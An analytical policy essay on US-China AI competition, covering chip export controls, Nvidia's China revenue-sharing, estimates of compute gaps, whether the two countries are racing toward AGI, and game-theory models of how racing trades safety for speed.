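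The United States answered the mineral controls with public money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. American officials had worried about rare earths for years and had already given the company smaller sums, but this deal was far larger, and Chinese export licensing had just forced some car factories to stop work. The deal is one of the best examples of one government's controls leading to the other's subsidy.

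### A share of Nvidia's sales

In April 2025 Washington also stopped sales of the H20, saying the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed the decision that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said selling China a less advanced chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) notes that he also tied the sales to Chinese shipments of materials that American supply chains needed.

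In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Four months later, Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the much stronger H200 to selected Chinese customers for a 25% share. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50% and that Huang had offered 15%. According to Huang, Trump saw the sales as an opportunity for the United States (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House China committee, had objected to the earlier deal, saying the government should not gamble with national security to raise revenue.

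Neither government has let many of the chips through. *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s by November 2026. But in July a department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue there (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026).

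Much of the delay came from Beijing, which first blocked the imports and then approved them case by case. ByteDance and Tencent each had American permission for up to 100,000 H200s but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese regulators had earlier questioned Nvidia about possible hidden access to its chips, but a desire to protect Huawei's customer base explains Beijing's restrictions at least as well as that security concern does.

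### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not import. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, put China's rented foreign capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of compute.)

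The Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, moved to close this route with a new rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips too, because of the risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt.

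The limit is low. The rule measures a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. By this measure an H100 scores about 15,800, and the rule applies above a total of 12 million:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

A training run that takes 100,000 such chips 100 days would take 760 of them about 36 years. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips abroad to adapt a model or serve some customers, but not to train a frontier model.

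### Customers and machines

The effect of a control on the rival's industry depends on what it takes away. If Nvidia cannot sell in China, its customers turn to Huawei, so the ban protects Huawei as a Chinese tariff would. If Huawei cannot get memory or SMIC cannot get machines, they have the customers but not the chips to sell them. For a Chinese chipmaker:

*chips sold = the smaller of (chips that customers want from it, chips that it can make)*

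Suppose a Chinese company can make 1 million chips a year, but customers want only 200,000 because they can buy Nvidia's. A subsidy for another factory would be wasted. If Washington then bans exports of Nvidia's chips to China, customers want 3 million from the Chinese company. The company sells all 1 million it can make, and a second factory looks like a good investment. If Washington also restricts exports of chipmaking machines and holds the company's output to 500,000, the company sells half as many. That is still more than twice what it sold before the controls, although Chinese buyers are short of 2.5 million chips.

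China now seems to be in the last of these situations. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. The next Nvidia chip that Washington blocks will therefore not give Huawei another sale this year, and will only leave a Chinese developer with less compute.

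Beijing is keeping out 580,000 licensed H200s. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 production. Beijing is giving up that computing power now so that investors in chip factories for 2028 can be confident of having customers.

Subsidies can do little to help chipmakers get machines that nobody will sell them, but China could use its money to buy machines before each new control took effect. ASML earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue in China, where chipmakers were buying the older lithography machines they could still get. Some of China's chip subsidies therefore went to a company in the Netherlands, a country that was helping Washington enforce the controls.

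### How far behind is China?

If the controls hold China back, China should have less compute and weaker models than the United States. It has much less compute, but its models are only a little behind.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They estimated how much heat the visible cooling equipment could remove, then how much power the computers could use, and then how many Huawei chips that power would run. They put the total at about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. If both ran their chips at the same share of full speed, Colossus 2 could finish the 100-day training run above in about nine days, and Horinger in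 about four months.

One pair of sites may not represent two countries, so the national shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are a useful check. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compares models' benchmark scores.

| What is compared | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **Large single sites** (Cottier and Bye) | Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity | Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger |
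| **AI chips made in 2026** (Epoch AI) | Huawei makes under 4% of Nvidia's total compute | Other Chinese designers, and the chips Google and Amazon design |
| **Where AI compute has gone since 2022** (Epoch AI) | 72% to the United States, about 10% to China | Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| **Best downloadable model and best public closed model** (Raschka) | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind | Models that developers have not released |

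If leading developers' training compute grows fourfold a year, as assumed earlier for subsidies, a sevenfold advantage equals a lead of about 17 months. A three-month gap would correspond to only about 40% more compute. Either compute matters less than the formula implies, or Chinese developers have more compute than the national shares suggest.

Chinese companies also have smuggled chips, in addition to those they rent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also contain a suspicious gap. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

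Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. This saves much of the work. According to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a White House official said that Moonshot had used both banned Nvidia chips and American models' answers to build Kimi K3, though Huang disagreed. The gap between American and Chinese models therefore partly reflects how well China can copy, and would probably be wider if copying were harder.

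Amazon's case suggests that compute alone doesn't explain the gap. Raschka calculates that Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, is about six months behind the best closed models. That is twice as far behind as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford.

### Do the controls backfire?

Critics say the controls create the competitor they are supposed to prevent. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, forecast that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would process 80,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines by 2027 (wafers are the discs from which chips are cut). It concluded that China could make millions of AI chips a year without Western factories. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production has sped up while the controls have been in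 place, and that scarcity probably encouraged the efficient methods Chinese developers have published.

The wafer forecast does not account for memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with only about 240,000 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory and half using a slower kind of memory. The rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Companies built up the stockpile before the December 2024 control, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

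The controls also seem to have made Huawei's best chip worse. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* pointed out that Huawei planned a less powerful chip for 2026 than its previous one. According to Epoch AI, the older Ascend 910C performs about 76% as much arithmetic as an H100, and the new Ascend 950 about 50%, though the 950 handles some newer number formats that make models cheaper to run. Many 910Cs contained silicon made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, and Huawei probably made it smaller because SMIC's process leaves more defects in large chips. Horinger, China's showcase for domestic chips, runs almost entirely on 910Cs, so it partly depends on foreign factories.

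Other evidence supports the critics. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and one forecast that Epoch AI uses puts the figure at 100,000 in 2028. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. Running a finished model is easier than training one, but each large user finds faults that Huawei can fix. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that another Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, has announced a chip that beats the H200 on some measures, though the company selected those results and they are little guide to how many such chips it can make.

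The two sides are partly talking about different things. The controls clearly reduce the compute Chinese developers have today, since these developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. It is much harder to say whether the controls have made China's own chip industry larger or smaller, because without them SMIC would have better machines but Huawei would have fewer customers.

Whether the controls make sense therefore depends largely on when compute matters most. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* recounts that some AI leaders thought transformative AI could arrive within two to five years, and so argued that it was essential to deny rivals compute now. On that view, the controls are justified even if they lead to a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind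 until 2030. But if the rivalry lasts for decades, the controls could trade China's dependence on Nvidia, a lasting American advantage, for a temporary one.

Repealing the controls might not restore China's dependence on foreign chips. When Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, many Chinese companies wanted to buy it, but Beijing held them back. This suggests that the controls were not the only reason for China's push to replace foreign chips. Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off ZTE and Huawei and then block sales of the H20, so they had little reason to trust a licence that Washington could withdraw.

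### Subsidies, controls and private effort

The shortage of foreign memory is the effect most safely attributed to the controls. Washington restricted a specific product on a known date, Chinese companies stockpiled it beforehand, and Huawei redesigned its chips around what was left. The controls are also much of the reason SMIC can't match TSMC's most advanced processes. SMIC was behind before 2019, but without the newest lithography machines it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area.

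SMIC and China's memory makers already had factories and trained engineers when the export controls began, largely because of subsidies. But many AI developers would not have used Chinese chips without the controls.

Huawei itself spent about 180 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, more than half the capital of the third Big Fund phase, though only part of this spending went to chips. Huawei also receives state support, so its spending can't be treated as purely private.

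The causes of CXMT's expansion can't be separated. State investors helped pay for its factories, the December 2024 export control gave it customers who had no legal foreign supplier, and a worldwide memory shortage raised its prices. Any of these would have encouraged it to grow. A comparison with Chinese memory makers that got less state money might help separate them, but good data are scarce. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, China's commerce ministry blacklisted TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see who made them, over its reporting on Huawei.

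Recent delays to Chinese models also have mixed causes. Z.AI, a Beijing developer, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation had contributed to a delay, and that the new rule on overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Because private companies took the measures against distillation, a slower release from Z.AI in 2026 would not by itself show that the government's controls were working.

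Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, though a company hurt by a rule has some reason to exaggerate the damage. If releases did come a year apart, each model would remain Moonshot's newest for twice as long. Its average gap with American models would then grow by about three months, even if every release came out as close to the frontier as before.

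### Reasons to escalate and to hold back

Washington can deny China advanced chips largely because TSMC makes most of them and follows American rules. That power will shrink as China builds its own industry, which is a reason to use it soon. But TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. The less China can buy from those factories, the less it loses if a war or blockade closes them, so a complete ban would remove one of its reasons to keep the peace.

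The controls have not yet gone nearly that far. They cover only a narrow range of chips, and Chinese companies still buy most other kinds from Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, presumably because so many of the world's phones, computers and appliances are made in China. Beijing therefore has good reasons both to avoid a war and to keep paying for chip factories that would make one less damaging.

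American subsidies have a similar effect on the United States. With a plant in Arizona to fall back on, it would lose less by leaving Taiwan undefended. Chinese planners could see the plant as preparation for a war or as a sign that Washington would stay out of one.

Washington's share of Nvidia's revenue also gives the government a financial reason to keep export controls in place while granting many exceptions. If Nvidia sold all 580,000 licensed H200s for $30,000 each, the government would collect about $4.4 billion, more than half of Intel's original CHIPS Act award. It would lose that income under either a total ban or free trade, because companies pay only to get a licence. Congress, however, is pressing for fewer exceptions. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about smuggled chips, and the Republican chairman said that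 "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Beijing can deny Washington this income by refusing the chips, but that would slow Chinese AI. If it buys them, cutting off rare earths again would put its chip supply at risk. The fee also helps Huawei. Nvidia would have to charge $40,000 per chip to keep $30,000 after paying 25%. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950, which does half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's chip, so the two would cost a Chinese buyer the same per unit of compute. Nvidia's software would still be much better, and Nvidia might absorb some of the fee. But any part of the fee it passes on makes American chips more expensive in the one large market where Huawei competes with them.

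## Are the United States and China really in a race?

American officials often justify subsidies and export controls by saying that the United States is in a race with China. The White House called its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, opens with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum speaking of an "AI arms race". Both guests thought the word "race" oversimplified what the two countries are doing.

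### The case that they are

In the 2025 strategy, the White House compares AI with the race to the Moon. It expects the country with the largest AI industry to set global standards and gain military and economic advantages. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes similar statements from both parties. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, warned that if the United States falls behind China in AI, it will fall behind everywhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals don't quite match those of the people using them.

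In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). AGI is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The commission wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts. President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme uses federal data and supercomputers for scientific research, not to build AGI.

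Much of the urgency comes from the belief that a small lead could become decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States had to stay ahead because superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might soon follow AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key Biden officials came to share much of this view after ChatGPT's release.

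The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research. If both countries improve at the same rate, then:

*leader's advantage = (growth factor per year)^(lead in years)*

A lead of a given length becomes far more valuable when AI progress speeds up. Suppose capability, however one measures it, grows fourfold a year. A three-month lead then makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI systems that do AI research raise the pace to fourfold a month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

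Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress would speed up so much, because returns to research usually diminish and developers would run short of chips and electricity. They also expect rivals to copy advances quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Even a 64-fold advantage might not win a war. Rendall and colleagues discuss some analysts who fear that advanced AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, but the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to prevent this.

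Some critics of racing accept that a lead would be decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this would make a race to superintelligence self-defeating, because it would increase the risk of war and of losing control of the AI. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also takes American and Chinese competition for AGI as its starting point, and the security scholars who contributed to it disagree about which part of that competition is most dangerous.

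Statements from China's government and companies also provide evidence of a race. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build a first-mover advantage. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to exploring paths towards AGI, according to Transformer. DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling the mystery of AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

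### The case that China has other aims

Chan (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not trying to reach AGI. He described several separate "races" that interest Chinese companies more than AGI does.

Chinese developers are pursuing efficiency and wide adoption. They rely heavily on "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text and so need less compute. By giving away model weights, Chinese companies have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. China also wants AI in physical machines. The robot maker Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and this kind of AI is one of the main targets of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. Of China's AI efforts, Chan compares only the drive for self-sufficiency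 in chips to the Manhattan Project.

China's policy documents mostly support Chan's view. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and Transformer found no mention of AGI in it. The Five-Year Plan describes AGI as something to explore, while Chan reports that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially in chips. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so in 2023 the Politburo may have meant systems like ChatGPT rather than a machine that matches people at everything.

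Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that today's methods can reach AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project to build it. Transformer adds that Beijing has not brought the country's compute under central control, as a serious state-led attempt would require. A secret programme would leave few public documents, but it would need enormous data centres, and the largest Chinese sites that satellite analysts have found are far smaller than the largest American ones.

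The strongest evidence against a race may be Beijing's decision to hold back hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect domestic chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and believed the first country to reach it would dominate the other, would hardly have done this. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it allowed the chip sales.

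Sceptics also cite the gap in spending between American and Chinese companies. Chan contrasts spending of $650 billion by four American companies in one year with $53 billion by Alibaba over three years.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| **$650 billion** for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 | An estimate from the investment firm Bridgewater, which Reuters reported in February 2026 | Expected spending by four companies |
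| **$53 billion** for Alibaba over three years | Alibaba's announcement of 380 billion yuan in February 2025 | One company's plan, which it later said it would exceed |
| **$80 billion** for Microsoft in 2025 | A Microsoft blog post from January 2025 | A plan for the financial year ending in June 2025, not a record of what the company spent |

The first two figures give an annual spending ratio of about 37 to 1, but that compares four American companies with Alibaba alone. On average, each of the four would be spending about nine times as much as Alibaba. A national ratio would also have to include ByteDance, Tencent and state lenders. In January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement, the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of finance for AI over five years, or nearly $30 billion a year. Companies will have to repay any of this money that they receive as loans.

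In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. That could be true only of government spending, because private investors put roughly eight times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones that year.

China spends far less on AI in total than the United States, but this is little evidence of what China wants. Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A company that cannot buy enough chips for a huge model has to work on smaller ones, whatever its ambitions. R. David Edelman, the podcast's other guest, suspects that the biggest American technology companies now have more cash to spend on AI than the Chinese state could raise for it. If he is right, the Chinese government would be spending less even if it were determined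 to reach AGI first.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In late 2017, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They treated this danger as separate from that of an actual race, and looked for ways of talking about AI that would encourage countries to work together.

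In 2018, companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had just announced its AI goals for 2030, and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not call the race imaginary. But in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case and describes the real race to AGI as one among mostly American companies.

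The belief that the two countries are racing could cause them to race. American leaders describe China as racing for dominance, which helps them win support for subsidies and export controls. Chinese officials who already wanted a self-sufficient chip industry can then cite American hostility to get larger budgets, which Americans take as proof that they were right. Edelman wonders whether Washington strengthened the nationalists in Beijing in this way, though he thinks nobody may ever know. Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

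Richardson's equations allow for something similar, since states that overestimate each other end up spending more.

Part of this chain is well supported. Chan says that two rounds of American controls, under Trump and then Biden, sharply accelerated China's chip effort. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes the controls and China's response as a "snowball effect". But China was responding to the loss of chips and machines, and would presumably have done so even if Washington had never mentioned a race. Talk of a race mattered here only if it helped produce the controls. Transformer attributes them partly to officials' fear that China might reach AGI first, though the Commerce Department did not give that as a reason in 2022.

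There is much less evidence that the rhetoric itself changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of the new American strategy, which speaks of a race for global dominance, made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules. The effect is plausible, but this is one person's remark.

The order of events also counts against the strongest version of the argument. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race began as a reaction to China's 2017 plan, so American talk could have intensified the rivalry but did not start it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that policymakers and industry leaders in both countries use the idea of an arms race to argue against regulation, though especially in the United States. Edelman thinks that officials in Washington more often use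 "race" to justify decisions after making them, and that the idea is more deeply built into policy in China.

### How companies have used the Chinese threat

The argument has been useful to American technology companies since at least 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

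The AI Now Institute thinks companies first used the race argument mainly to resist privacy and competition laws, and have more recently also used it to seek public investment and subsidies.

OpenAI's submissions to the US government support this account. In March 2025 it told the White House that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could train on data that copyright law kept from American ones. It also asked for federal protection from state AI laws. In October 2025 it asked the government to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres, and suggested grants and loans for manufacturers to counter China.

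Other examples look weaker when checked against the original documents. Transformer cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 warning to the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In the transcript, he makes this point while also saying that companies should get special consent before using such features.

Transformer also lists up to $10 billion in contracts for the software company Palantir and $249 million for Scale AI, both of which had warned about China. Both sums are upper limits. The army signed Palantir's agreement in 2025, largely to combine 75 existing contracts into one, and the $249 million limit covered Scale AI and 78 other suppliers. Neither figure shows how much new money, if any, the companies received because of their warnings.

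Appeals to competition with China have a mixed record in American AI policy, although Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything in Washington is enough to get it done. Technology lobbyists said that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was vital to the race, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump later ordered federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign warning that a Californian safety bill would help China. The governor vetoed the bill, but his explanation did not mention China.

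Companies also propose opposite ways for the United States to stay ahead of China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter chip controls to keep China behind, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business reasonably well.

People who would profit from a larger budget can still be right when they warn about China. Schmidt's commission took China seriously as a competitor in 2021, and by December 2026 the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best American ones.

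The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed two of the think tanks that it says shaped Biden's policy. Its article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the article does not independently confirm what he says elsewhere.

Both governments also hold shares in strategic technology companies, which shows more convincingly than a speech that each considers the industry too important to leave to private investors. But the US government owns a tenth of Intel and the Chinese government less than a third of one percent of DeepSeek, and these stakes are poor evidence that either is trying to reach AGI first. The short gap between American and Chinese models is also poor evidence of this, because it reflects the abilities of companies rather than the aims of governments.

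### China's aims and the meaning of "race"

The public evidence suggests that China's leaders have not so far made it a goal to reach AGI before the United States. That could change, and sceptics of a race would have to reconsider if Beijing took control of the country's largest data centres, put its leading developers under military secrecy or began importing every Nvidia chip it could get. China has reportedly already told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, which may be a small step in that direction. Whether a short lead would bring lasting power is another factual question, but it depends more on how the technology develops than on China's intentions.

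Other disagreements are about what "race" means. On the podcast Chan rejected the idea of an AI race, but in another Brookings explainer he called AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence". These views are consistent if he was rejecting a sprint to a single finish line and describing a long rivalry. Arbel and Tokson likewise deny that there is a finish line but accept that an American lead is worth having.

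The United States and China could be in an arms race even if China is not racing to AGI, because an arms race doesn't need a finish line. Their competition over chips comes closest to an arms race, since American export controls and China's drive for self-sufficiency have each been partly a response to the other.

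## Under what conditions do racing states gain from cooperating?

Two rival governments gain from cooperating when each would rather see both hold back than both race. This shared preference is not enough to make cooperation last, because each may do even better by racing while the other holds back. Game theorists have built several models of this choice, nearly all of which describe a race to one very powerful AI system that could cause a disaster. This is a narrower contest than the one over chips, and China's leaders do not seem to have entered it so far. The models are still useful for working out what would tip such a race towards restraint, and whether public money helps or hurts.

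### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, proposed the model on which most later work builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability that it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so:

*score = capability − safety*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

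Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number μ. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is close to 0, skipping precautions decides the race, and in equilibrium (when no team would gain by changing its choice alone) no team takes any precautions.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. To overtake the leader, the second team must be less safe than the leader by more than the leader's advantage in capability. The leader can therefore afford some safety, up to the point where overtaking would become worthwhile:

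*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that do not know even that. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
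|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 10 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

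Surprisingly, knowing where they stand in the race can make teams take more risks. A team that knows nothing about its position is reluctant to cut corners on safety, since doing so might spoil a victory it would have won anyway. Once the teams discover that they are close, both have a reason to take that risk.

Some of the model's assumptions matter a good deal for governments. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival. Each team's capability is given at the start and no team can buy more, so the model cannot represent a subsidy.

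### What each side knows about the other

In the original model the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a measure of how much a small lead counts, which they call decisiveness:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−decisiveness × lead))*

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the lead is the gap in scores after deducting what each side loses by doing safety work. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88% if it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because skimping on safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

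If states learn each other's capabilities, those with very different capabilities compete less, while those with similar capabilities compete more recklessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In one of their simulations, open information is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, yet by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race.

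The cases were chosen to fit the model, so they do not test it. The missile case also shows a state building more weapons, which is not the same as taking fewer precautions. It does support the earlier point from Richardson's equations that overestimating a rival can be expensive.

AI today looks more like a decisive race than an indecisive one. Developers can predict fairly well that more compute will improve a model, and the best public American and Chinese models are only about three months apart. If AI is a decisive race, publishing exactly how good each side's best system is could make both sides less careful. None of these results is a reason to oppose sharing proof that a rival is keeping an agreement, which is a different kind of information.

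### A race-or-pause game

A simpler game shows how the choice changes with the danger. Its numbers are invented. Two states each decide whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 100, losing 0, a shared pause 40 to each and a catastrophe −200 to each. If both race, each wins half the time and there is a chance p of catastrophe. If only one races, it wins, but the chance of catastrophe is p/2. The average results for one state are:

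- *both pause: 40*
- *both race: 50 × (1 − p) − 200p = 50 − 250p*
- *it races alone: 100 × (1 − p/2) − 200 × p/2 = 100 − 150p*
- *it pauses while the rival races: −200 × p/2 = −100p*

A joint pause beats a joint race when 40 is more than 50 − 250p, which means p above 0.04. So even a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to make both states better off pausing. But it is nowhere near enough to make them pause:

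| Chance of catastrophe if both race | Best reply to a rival that pauses | Best reply to a rival that races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.04** | Race | Race | Both race, and both prefer it to a joint pause |
| **0.04 to 1/3** | Race | Race | A prisoner's dilemma: both race but would rather both pause |
| **1/3 to 0.4** | Race | Pause | Each wants to be the only one racing |
| **Above 0.4** | Pause | Pause | Both pause without needing an agreement |

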